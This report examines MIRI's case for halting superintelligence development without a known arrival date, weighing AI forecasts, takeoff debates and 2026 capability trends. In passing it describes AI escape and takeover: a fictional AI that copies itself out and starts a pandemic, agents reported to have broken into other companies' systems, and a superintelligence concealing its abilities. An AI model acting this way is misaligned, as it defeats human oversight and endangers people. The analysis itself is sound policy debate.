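# MIRI's case for halting AI development without knowing when superintelligence will arrive

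## MIRI's call for a halt and what it says about dates

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that wants governments to stop the development of artificial superintelligence (ASI) worldwide. ASI is AI that substantially surpasses humans at all or nearly all mental tasks. Nobody has built it, though some AI companies openly plan to. MIRI's leaders believe that whoever first builds it with today's methods will probably cause human extinction. They do not claim to know when that might happen, but they think governments should act anyway.

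A timeline is a person's view of when AI will reach some stated level. It is more informative as a probability distribution, such as a 10% chance by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2035, than as a single year. Many published timelines concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly human-level ability across most mental tasks. Definitions of AGI differ, so two forecasters who name the same year may be predicting different things. Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. A halt, in MIRI's sense, is an enforced international stop to work that advances toward superintelligence, and it would leave existing AI applications in use.

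### How the call developed

According to *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, MIRI worked from 2000 until about 2022 mainly on technical research into how people could build smarter-than-human AI without a catastrophe, and only then turned to raising the alarm. In 2023, just after the signatories of an open letter had asked for a six-month pause, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in TIME magazine that a moratorium on large training runs (the long computations that produce a new model) had to be "indefinite and worldwide", with no exception for governments or militaries (Yudkowsky 2023, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*).

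In 2024 this became MIRI's programme. In its communications strategy for that year, MIRI said it aimed to convince the major powers to shut down the development of the most capable AI systems "before it is too late". It also made a smaller request, for an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional capacity to impose a halt, which governments can build before they decide to use it. In a footnote, MIRI said that never building superintelligence would be tragic, but that people should first learn how to build it safely. That September, MIRI (2024) proposed both the ban and the off switch in a two-page briefing on extinction risk.

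The longer statements date from 2025. MIRI published the essay *The Problem* on its website in February. In September, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller and has a large online supplement. In November, MIRI's governance researchers published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would halt dangerous advances in capability while people keep access to present, safe applications.

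In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien (2026) marked the book's first anniversary by reviewing what had happened since it came out. They list AI agents that do hours of software work unaided, the AI company Anthropic's discovery that its model Mythos could hack at the level of a nation state, and agents at its rival OpenAI that got onto the internet and, in July 2026, broke into other companies' systems. Soares discussed the July attack on a podcast that the magazine Fortune covered in October 2026. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reported that the attack encouraged him because it had publicly demonstrated parts of his argument without, as far as anyone knows, doing lasting harm.

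### The argument

MIRI's writers have spread their reasoning over all these documents and do not number it. In order, it goes roughly like this:

1. If anyone builds ASI with anything like present methods and understanding, it will probably kill everyone.
2. Nobody knows when ASI will arrive.
3. Nobody knows which level of capability is the dangerous one.
4. A clear warning may not come in time, and governments may not heed it if it does.
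5. So governments should stop the work now.

MIRI states the first premise more strongly in some places than in others. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in the book that everyone "will die". A year later, in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, Soares (2026) called this the most likely outcome. He added that a weaker view had become mainstream among AI researchers, namely that a rush to superintelligence carries at least a 10% chance of extinction. The word "probably" above follows the more cautious wording, which is enough for the argument.

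MIRI gives several reasons for expecting catastrophe. It sees no ceiling at the human level, because transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, engineers can add hardware to an AI far more easily than evolution could enlarge a brain, and AI can speed up AI research. A system able to finish long and difficult projects has to keep working toward some outcome despite obstacles, as a chess program works toward winning, and it can do this without feelings. Developers cannot yet choose that outcome. They adjust billions of numbers until the system's behaviour scores well, but good behaviour in training need not come from the intended goal, much as natural selection for reproduction left humans with a taste for junk food. Whatever its goal, an ASI could usually serve it better with more resources and no rivals, and humans need those resources and could build a rival.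 Developers can only test their methods on AIs too weak to take over, and the methods must then work on the first attempt with one that is strong enough.

Every step of this argument has critics. Kraus (2025) reviewed the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* and judged the case unproven because nobody has settled how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win a conflict, or what society will do on the way to ASI. He gave particular weight to the possibility that each generation of AI could help researchers make the next one safe. Readers of *The Problem* on the forum LessWrong, where MIRI reposted it in August 2025, argued about takeoff speed, or how quickly AI would go from human level to far beyond it. One critic thought that if AIs of about human ability existed for three years before vastly superhuman ones, takeover would be about a third as likely.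 A defender of the essay asked whether a three-year window would change what anyone ought to do. This disagreement about speed leaves the starting date open, since a fast takeoff could begin in 2027 or in 2060.

The rest of the report tests the premises about timing and does not try to settle premise 1, which remains in dispute. The dangerous threshold in premise 3 is the level of capability beyond which people could no longer stop or correct a misaligned AI. MIRI's *The Problem* equates this threshold with the arrival of ASI, but an AI can cross it before becoming superintelligent. This happens in Yudkowsky and Soares's fictional story, where, as Kraus retells it, the AI steals a copy of itself and starts a pandemic, and only afterwards becomes a true superintelligence. A government that watched only for full ASI could therefore miss the dangerous threshold.

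Premise 4 concerns warning shots, harmful or alarming events short of catastrophe that could move governments to act. The book's online resources say "Maybe" to whether there will be any, and that people who want to use warning shots must prepare now. MIRI doubts that governments will get a clear warning and act on it, partly because a superintelligent adversary would hide what it could do until it could strike decisively. Even clear evidence might not produce the will to stop, because the cost of a shutdown rises as the world economy comes to depend more on AI.

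### What MIRI says about time

MIRI declines to forecast when ASI will arrive, but it has given rough ranges. In the September 2024 briefing, it was uncomfortable ruling out ASI within a year or two and would have been surprised if it took several decades. In *The Problem*, MIRI kept the lower end of that range but shortened the upper end, and would be "moderately surprised" if the wait were still two decades. The range in the web version of the briefing, *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats*, is similar. MIRI would not be surprised if ASI arrived in two or five years, but would be if it took more than twenty. The briefings give ranges for ASI, while the range in *The Problem* is for "AI more capable than any human", which is a lower bar, although MIRI expects ASI to follow quickly.

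More than two years have passed since the 2024 briefing without ASI. That does not refute the briefing, since MIRI said only that it could not rule out an early date, but it shows how little MIRI committed to. "Uncomfortable ruling out" could describe a probability of 3% or 30%, and the difference matters for a policy as costly as a worldwide halt.

Soares has been more definite in conversation. On the podcast that Fortune covered, the host, Nicholas Thompson, asked him whether he saw a better than even chance that humans would be gone in ten years. "More than 50% that we don't have a decade at this point" was how it looked to him, Gioino reported. If the cause he has in mind is ASI, a timeline follows by arithmetic. The chance of extinction by ASI within ten years equals the chance that ASI arrives in that time, multiplied by the chance that it then kills everyone within the ten years:

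P(extinction) = P(arrival) × P(extinction | arrival)

The last factor cannot exceed 1, so a product above 0.5 requires an arrival probability above 0.5. If the last factor is 0.9, the probability of arrival within the decade must be above about 56%. If Soares was allowing for some chance that governments step in, his timeline without intervention is even shorter. This is Soares's own spoken answer, and MIRI has not adopted it as a forecast.

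MIRI's research leadership puts the probability of extinction "upward of 90%" without what *The Problem* calls an aggressive near-term policy response. Others who take the danger seriously give lower or wider estimates. MIRI quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, at 10% within twenty years and on another occasion at more than 50%, and Jan Leike, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, at between 10% and 90%.

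MIRI attaches no deadline to its 90% estimate of extinction, but making the estimate conditional on the lack of a "near-term" government response introduces a view about dates. If ASI were sixty years off, governments could do nothing for thirty years, then act aggressively and still be in time, so the lack of a near-term response would be no reason to expect extinction. An estimate above 90% requires believing either that ASI will probably come before a later response could, or that a later response would fail for some other reason.

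### Three readings of "regardless of date"

People who meet this argument often take it as a case for halting AI whatever the date. That can mean several things.

MIRI may mean only that nobody needs an exact date to justify a halt. A homeowner buys fire insurance without knowing when a fire will happen, but wouldn't buy it yet if the house could not burn for the next fifty years. The case for a halt therefore still depends on a fair chance that superintelligence will arrive soon.

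MIRI's case for a halt may mean that nobody needs a timeline, because a person with no idea whether ASI is likelier in 2030 or 2090 already has enough reason to stop. Defending this view requires a rule for acting in ignorance, such as guarding against the worst case however improbable it is. Such a rule could no longer apply if good evidence showed that ASI was remote.

Or it may mean that halting now is right no matter when ASI will arrive, even for someone certain that it is sixty years away. That claim needs a reason to halt today that does not depend on the danger being near.

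MIRI plainly argues for acting without knowing the exact date. In the book's online supplement, under *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare themselves to the physicist Leo Szilard, who could warn of atomic weapons in 1939 but could not date them. "We need to be able to act from a position of uncertainty", they write. They also say that a number of researchers increasingly fear time is short, that it is unclear how much more warning anyone will get, and that therefore "humanity should react soon". These are loose statements about probability, and someone who firmly believed in a late date would have to reject them. *The Problem* also relies partly on timing when it argues against waiting, because it cites both the difficulty of predicting the point of no return and "the fast pace of AI development", and only the first would still apply if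 development slowed.

The claim that no timeline is needed goes further than MIRI's wording, though readers can easily infer it because premise 1 has no date in it. Another page of the supplement, *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, says that the outcome is the same whether AI surpasses humans quickly or slowly, but that the possibility of a fast takeoff makes it important to act soon. Premise 1 is also limited to ASI built with "anything like present methods". An ASI built in 2070 might rely on techniques and an understanding that nobody has today, in which case the premise would not cover it.

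MIRI comes closest to justifying a halt on every timeline in the briefings, where it wants ASI delayed "as soon as we can for as long as necessary", and in its remark that alignment could take multiple generations of researchers. Neither statement quite justifies one. If ordinary progress would take sixty years to reach ASI, alignment researchers could use that time without any halt, and governments could impose one toward the end. The case for halting now also requires that a later halt would come too late or could not be enforced. MIRI does hold something like this. In the book's online resources, it defends a ban on research, on top of limits on how many advanced AI chips individuals may own, by arguing that further breakthroughs might make it practically impossible to stop people from building superintelligence. This claim about enforcement could be true even if ASI were far away.

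The off switch is easier to support than a halt, because someone who expects ASI in 2070 could agree to build the switch promptly and still vote against a halt today. MIRI wants it built promptly to keep the option of a shutdown "if or when there is sufficient political will", and hopes for wider support because the same machinery would help in lesser AI accidents.

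## Why MIRI says the arrival date cannot be known

### Easy calls and hard calls

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish easy calls from hard calls. They consider it an easy call that smarter-than-human AI is coming unless somebody prevents it, but they do not claim to be able to predict the year, which they consider a hard call.

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) argued that it is easy to predict that someone will eventually build AGI, because people keep working on it and making progress, and the human brain proves that general intelligence is possible. This prediction doesn't require knowing who will build AGI or how. The arrival date does depend on such details, so a forecaster who gets any one of them wrong will probably get the date wrong too.

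MIRI's model for acting on an easy call is Szilard, who was the first to see that a nuclear chain reaction was possible. His 1939 warning was right, but he could not have predicted that the first atomic weapon would be ready for testing in six years.

Szilard's letter, which Albert Einstein signed, asked for more nuclear research, though. Szilard feared that Germany would get the bomb first, and he wanted the government to secure uranium and help physicists speed up their experiments. Acting on that request without a date risked little money. If the bomb had needed thirty years, the United States would have paid for some physics earlier than it had to. The losses from a worldwide halt to AI research grow the longer it lasts, so it matters a good deal whether the danger is six years off or sixty. The comparison supports MIRI's claim that a warning can be correct, and worth acting on, without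 a date, but it doesn't particularly support a halt. People who want their own country to reach ASI first could use it just as well.

### Yudkowsky's case against dates

Long before the book, Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that people cannot predict when new technologies will arrive. He pointed out that even the inventors were badly wrong shortly before they succeeded. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and in 1903 they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

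Yudkowsky argued that people make forecasts like these because they can't see how to do the thing, not because they know which steps are missing, and that this feels the same fifty years before the event as two years before it. Most people are in a worse position to forecast than Wright or Fermi, because the date depends on what the leading project knows, and outsiders know less. Researchers also judge the difficulty by the tools they have today. Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how many years it takes before one graduate student can do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks at the start of that period. The most common answer was five.

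Yudkowsky doubted that the experts had any model behind their dates. At one conference, most of a panel of famous AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered hesitantly. One expected AI to stay below 80% on Winograd schemas, sentences with a pronoun that a reader needs common sense to resolve. A few months later, AI scores on that test jumped unexpectedly, though not to 80%.

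He also cited a 2017 survey of 352 machine-learning researchers. One group estimated a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people within 121 years. Another group, answering almost the same question about every task, gave a 50% chance within 44 years. Yudkowsky attributed the gap to surveyors asking for an estimate that nobody can make. A commenter on LessWrong suggested instead that the first group had already dated a series of easier jobs and pushed the last one back to stay consistent. But if the order of the questions can move an answer by 77 years, the respondents did not have a firm view.

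Yudkowsky concluded that confident predictions of timing are rarely possible more than a year or two ahead. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), which announced the essay, quoted his warning that people who do not act under this uncertainty will, in the average case, not act "until after it's essentially over". But his historical cases are anecdotes, and he picked them because they are surprising. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten recalled an opposite case, nuclear fusion, which people have expected to be twenty years away for the past sixty years.

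The 2021 essay discusses forecasters who tried to make better predictions by basing them on measurements. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a human brain performs about 10^13 operations a second, calculated when supercomputers would match it, and predicted human-level AI around 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, slightly early, but human-level AI did not arrive with them.

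Yudkowsky's diagnosis was that the date depends on three things, of which Moravec could measure one. In symbols (which are not Yudkowsky's), people can first build AGI at the earliest time t when

C(t) ≥ R(K(t))

Available computing power has followed a fairly smooth trend. Nobody knows how to graph what researchers know about building minds, or how much computing power they would need at any given level of knowledge. That requirement falls as their knowledge grows, so available computing power must reach it at some point, which is why the eventual arrival of superintelligence is easy to predict. The brain shows only how much computation evolution needed, and engineers will use other methods. Yudkowsky compared Moravec's reasoning to noticing that the brain runs on 20 watts and predicting that AGI will arrive when machines can draw 20 watts.

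Yudkowsky's main target was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy, which refined the biological method. Cotra gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. He thought these dates were no better founded than Moravec's, and noted that her median fit Charles Platt's old observation that forecasts always put AI about thirty years away.

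Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compared Cotra's report with events and found that much of it had held up. Progress had come mainly from computing power, as Cotra expected, and spending on data centres had grown about as fast as the report assumed. But better methods increased what each unit of computing power could achieve by about 200% a year, where Cotra had assumed 30%. Because of this and some smaller underestimates, the report put growth in effective computing power at 3.6-fold a year, when it was actually 10.7-fold.

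A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose AGI takes twelve orders of magnitude more effective computing power than the models of 2020 used, and that this power grows at a constant rate, a simpler assumption than Cotra's. If g is the yearly growth factor, the wait from 2020 is 12 / log₁₀(g) years. With g = 3.6, that is about 22 years, or 2042. With g = 10.7, it is about 12 years, or 2032.

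So Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's median was too late, but his reason was partly wrong. He had expected some new kind of AI to make the calculation irrelevant, and suspected that scaling up the existing GPT design would stop producing gains not far beyond GPT-3. Neither had happened by 2026. Cotra's method also has some value, since it gives roughly today's estimates after one correction. However, she had warned that algorithmic progress was the input she had studied least, and her model still gave less than a 10% chance to a date as early as the present median.

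### The record of AI forecasts

In the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares cite forecasts that placed AI milestones too late. In 2021 the estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus for the first "truly general AI" was 2049. It moved to 2037 by 2022 and to 2033 by 2023. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July 2025.

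Forecasters underestimated AI progress on other questions too. The 2.3% comes from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the questions that had come due. On four measures of AI progress, including the Olympiad, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what actually happened. Specialists in the field did better, at 24.6%.

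More recent forecasts have also often been too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous eighteen months of progress. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. Todd himself had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

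These misses are poor evidence that nobody can know the date, because the forecasts were all too late. If forecasters reliably err in that direction, anyone can improve on them by predicting earlier dates. The misses support the view that AI will come sooner than people think, which is itself a claim about the date. To show that the date is unknowable, MIRI would also need forecasts that were too early, and Yudkowsky and Soares give figures only for those that were too late.

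Early failed predictions are easy to find. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. That took until 1997. In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. *How We're Predicting AI* examined 95 old timelines collected by researchers at the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. It found that the experts' predictions contradicted one another and looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed. Forecasters also tended to put AI 15 to 25 years in the future, regardless of when they were writing.

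Yudkowsky was among those whose forecasts were too early. In 1999, as a teenager, he called 2020 the most realistic date for an AI to improve itself into superintelligence, and he owned a T-shirt with "Singularity 2005" spray-painted on it. In 2001 he guessed "probably around 2008 or 2010", according to Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous list of failed forecasts. He brings up the 1999 forecast himself in the 2021 essay and says the correct answer at the time was "I don't know". *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a career in which each stage followed some "dramatic and seemingly overconfident belief" about technology.

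Yudkowsky now avoids naming years, though he conceded in 2021 that his behaviour implied a median well before 2050. One reader of Astral Codex Ten objected that nobody can check or learn from a forecast without a date. Yudkowsky's one partial exception is a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan, about which he was not entirely serious. Caplan paid him $100, and Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world by January 1, 2030.

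Some forecasts from the current boom were also too early. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions. The Olympiad gold came true on time, and the ledger marked the other four as missed. Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021, and Elon Musk expected it to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and OpenAI's Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Five famous predictions are a small and unrepresentative sample. In Todd's larger comparison, company leaders were only a little too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen.

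The tournament forecasters who underestimated AI progress also overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 10,000 tonnes. The Forecasting Research Institute found no link between accuracy on these short-run questions and views about long-run risk, so we can't use the scores to decide whose long-run forecasts to trust.

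This longer record supports MIRI's case better than the misses MIRI cites. From the 1950s to about 2010, the famous wrong forecasts were too early, so a sensible person might have learned to add decades to any AI forecast. Doing that in the 2020s would have made forecasts badly wrong, and subtracting years now could do the same if progress slows. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, an 80,000 Hours review that MIRI cites, found that all the expert groups it covered had shortened their estimates in recent years, but that none was reliable enough to rule AGI before 2030 in or out.

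### Probabilities over years

People can have information about a date without knowing it. A reader of *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* gave the example of rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is 20 rolls, and it is still 20 just before the roll that ends the game. A player can't tell when the 1 is coming, but one who knows the die can calculate that the chance of a 1 within ten rolls is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. AI is harder to forecast because nobody knows how many sides the die has, and the number may change from year to year. People can still use evidence about computing power, methods and spending to judge some periods more likely than others.

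A probability distribution over arrival years expresses this kind of partial knowledge, and it can include some probability that superintelligence never arrives. The mode is the most likely year. The median is the year by which the chance of arrival reaches 50%. An 80% interval leaves out the earliest 10% and the latest 10% of the probability.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) that most people should spread their probability over a wide range of arrival dates. His own distribution for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. This definition is close to the threshold MIRI considers dangerous, closer than most definitions of AGI.

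Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* and a leading advocate of short timelines, also spreads his forecast over a wide range of dates. Ord reproduces his forecast for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord divides the probability by US presidential term, with 28% in the present term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. On these figures, a government that prepared only for the most likely term would have about a two-in-three chance of being wrong.

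Ord has two reasons for wanting such a wide range of possible arrival dates. Well-informed people disagree, and nobody can safely assume that all the others are mistaken. Many of those people are also very unsure themselves. Yudkowsky would accept the uncertainty but would not defer to other forecasters. In the 2021 essay he refused to move his estimate at all toward Open Philanthropy's, because he thought its method was bad. That is reasonable for someone who has found a real flaw in a forecast, but Ord's advice is better for an official who cannot tell which experts are mistaken.

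Some of the disagreement is over what "AGI" means. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain that hikers can see clearly from below, though they cannot say exactly when they have entered it. Even with a perfect record of the next thirty years, people might still disagree about which year AGI arrived.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

On November 10, 2026, Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project moved their dates much earlier. They had learned that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, the chance of so large an effect by November had been under 4% even in their most aggressive model.

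Other forecasters expect AGI much later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a spring survey in which most experts expected AGI before 2100 and the median forecast was 2050. In October, the investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* predicted "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, and Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asked how anybody could score the prediction.

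| Forecaster | What has to happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | An AI company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| *State of AI Report*, October 2026, in Lee | "AGI", with no definition | 2027 |
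| Ord, in Forethought, 2026 | AI could take over if misaligned, and doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038 |
| Expert panel of the Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists, meaning (according to Lee) AI that beats the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the human cost | Median 2050 |

The gap between 2027 and 2050 is partly due to different definitions. The panel counts AGI as having arrived only when it is affordable and most panellists agree that it exists, which could be years after a company has automated its own research. The panel also answered in April and May, before METR's estimate. Definitions do not explain the whole gap, though, because Ord's threshold is at least as demanding as the AI Futures Project's and his median falls between the two dates.

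The November update shows how quickly a careful forecast can change. Earlier in the year, Kokotajlo gave at most a 27% chance that AI would match top experts by 2028. He and his colleagues now give 35–65% for nearly the same milestone before 2028, and METR's report was their biggest reason. But METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold. Kokotajlo's estimates have also moved in the other direction. A few years ago, his median date for AI that could do almost any remote job was 2027, and he then pushed it later.

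Yudkowsky thought that timing could sometimes be predicted a year or two ahead, and the AI Futures Project's forecast of 2027 now falls within that range. If the forecast is right, the date is becoming known, and supporters of a halt can simply say that ASI is close. Otherwise, it will be another forecast that set the date too early.

### Why ignorance does not make every year equally likely

Treating every year as equally likely because nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive is still a strong opinion about the near future, though the person who holds it may not notice. The chance of arrival within a decade depends on how many years the probability is spread over. It is 10% if the spread covers the next hundred years and 1% if it covers the next thousand. Yudkowsky made a similar point in the 2021 essay about a forecast whose median is 50,000 years away, which looks humble because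 it is so wide but implies about 99% confidence that AGI will not arrive in the next thousand years.

Officials can also misuse uncertainty by choosing the date that suits them. Ord imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and who carries on as if it won't because the experts also find it credible that it won't. Astral Codex Ten calls this the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy, treating doubt about a forecast as a reason to believe nothing unusual will happen. If a forecast is unreliable, the event could also come sooner than predicted.

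If MIRI is right that the arrival date cannot be known, nobody should plan on a single year, whether 2027 or 2050. A policy has to be tolerable across the whole range of plausible dates, including the near ones. Forecasters disagree widely about how much weight the near dates deserve. Ord gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, while the AI Futures Project thinks AI could well surpass top experts within thirteen months. MIRI's own loose range, from a year or two to about two decades, would fit either view. Someone deciding whether to halt AI development now must choose between such estimates or show that the choice makes no difference.

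## Why MIRI says the dangerous level of capability cannot be located

MIRI's third premise is that nobody knows which level of capability is dangerous. If so, the next model could reach that level whether people expect superintelligence in 2027 or 2050, so it might seem unnecessary to choose between forecasts. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for this premise in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, starting with the difference between people and chimpanzees.

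### The comparison with chimpanzees

Human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts, and the main anatomical difference is that a human brain is three or four times larger. The wiring also differs somewhat, and humans have a more developed prefrontal cortex, but they have no extra module for engineering. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually, yet only humans went to the Moon. Yudkowsky and Soares call this a threshold effect, in which slightly more of the same underlying stuff produces a very large change in capability.

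Nobody knows what made the difference. It may have been language, or abstract concepts, or several abilities that each had to become good enough before they could work together. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody can tell how far a present-day AI is from a similar change. A model three or four times larger might be enough, or the change might take a new design and ten years of research.

The comparison is little help in estimating how much larger an AI would have to be. To show how quickly an AI can triple in size, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, and that an unofficial estimate for GPT-4 is 1.8 trillion. The same figures imply that AIs tripled in size five or six times in four years without becoming superintelligent.

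MIRI accepts that AIs may not repeat the human pattern. AIs had some knowledge of language and science from the beginning, so whatever effect these had on early humans may not recur. But AIs may lack abilities that early humans had, such as good long-term memory and continual learning, and gaining one of these could improve all their other abilities at once.

### Sharp thresholds and hidden ones

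MIRI's argument combines two claims that could each be true without the other: capability has a sharp threshold, and nobody can see that threshold in advance.

The nuclear chain reaction, Yudkowsky and Soares's own example of a threshold effect, has a sharp threshold that could be located in advance. Each splitting uranium atom releases neutrons that can split more atoms. If each neutron leads to slightly less than one new neutron on average, the reaction dies out, and if it leads to slightly more than one, the reaction grows. Adding uranium raises this average smoothly past one. When Fermi's team built the first reactor in 1942, they measured the neutrons as the pile grew and predicted which layer would make the reaction self-sustaining. They knew what to measure because they had a theory of chain reactions. Researchers have no such theory of intelligence, which is why MIRI thinks the dangerous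 level of AI capability can't be located.

A threshold can also be hard to see when progress is gradual. AI could improve steadily while companies and governments handed it more of their work, until people could no longer stop a misaligned system. No chart would show a sudden jump, and officials might recognise the point only after it had passed.

For a government deciding when to stop, it matters more that the threshold is hidden than that it is sharp. Officials could let development run until just before a sharp threshold if they could see it coming, but if they can't, they have no known safe place to stop, however smooth the progress. Sharpness affects how much time they have once they notice a problem, but even smooth growth can leave little time. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of bacteria that double every hour. A colony takes a day or two to become visible and then only a few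 hours to cover the dish.

### How automated AI research could produce a jump

The best-developed reason to expect a sharp threshold in AI is that AI can help to build better AI. Suppose that one improvement makes AI research more productive, and that this leads to further improvements worth r times the first. Those lead to improvements worth r², and so on. If r is below 1, the total is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

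With r = 0.5, the original improvement ends up worth twice as much, with r = 0.9 ten times as much, and with r = 0.99 a hundred times. Once r reaches 1, the sum has no limit, and progress keeps building on itself until something else holds it back, such as a shortage of chips or the time that experiments take. Gradual improvement in AI's research skill could take r from 0.9 to 1. This simplifies the feedback loop that Yudkowsky and Soares describe without equations in the supplement.

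Nobody has published a good measurement of r, and reports from inside the companies are mixed. In October 2026, Google DeepMind said its progress had not sped up significantly, although AI was writing most of its production code. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment. But at the end of November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

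The two statements conflict less than they seem to. The News International describes recursive self-improvement as AI systems helping scientists design, train and debug their successors, which is much weaker than a runaway loop. If each new advance is harder to find than the last, a lab could depend heavily on that help just to maintain its pace. The AI Futures Project's estimate of a 1.7-fold speed-up measures how much AI adds to research now, so r could still be well below 1.

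### The case that progress is smooth

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI, gave the best-known arguments for smooth progress. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, he argued that before anyone builds an AI that transforms the economy, somebody will build one that is nearly as good, and competing companies will put it to use. He expected the world economy to double over four years before it first doubled in a single year. He thought smooth progress would make AI's large effects begin earlier, because people would not have to wait for one decisive invention.

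Christiano also answered the chimpanzee comparison. Evolution never selected chimpanzees for doing science or building machines, so it is not surprising that they are bad at both. When natural selection began to favour the abilities that technology depends on, human ancestors improved quickly. AI companies try to make every model as useful as possible, so they should find most of the useful abilities gradually, not all at once. This is a strong reply to the claim that AI will probably repeat the human jump, but a weaker one to the claim that the threshold is hidden, because companies select for usefulness and nobody knows how much usefulness makes an AI impossible to stop.

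Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about this at length in late 2021, in written conversations that MIRI published. They had trouble finding anything to bet on, because they expected much the same from the next few years and differed mainly about what would happen near the end. They did disagree about whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave this about an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. AI did reach that level, so someone who had trusted the two men equally should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one, on that evidence alone. But the question was about how fast AI would improve at mathematics, and fast improvement can still be smooth.

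### Capability trends in 2026

The most widely used measure of general progress is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. It combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI) into one score per model. Epoch set the scale arbitrarily by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and it measures other models against those two. A score is therefore meaningless without another to compare it with, as Globaia explains beside its chart of the index.

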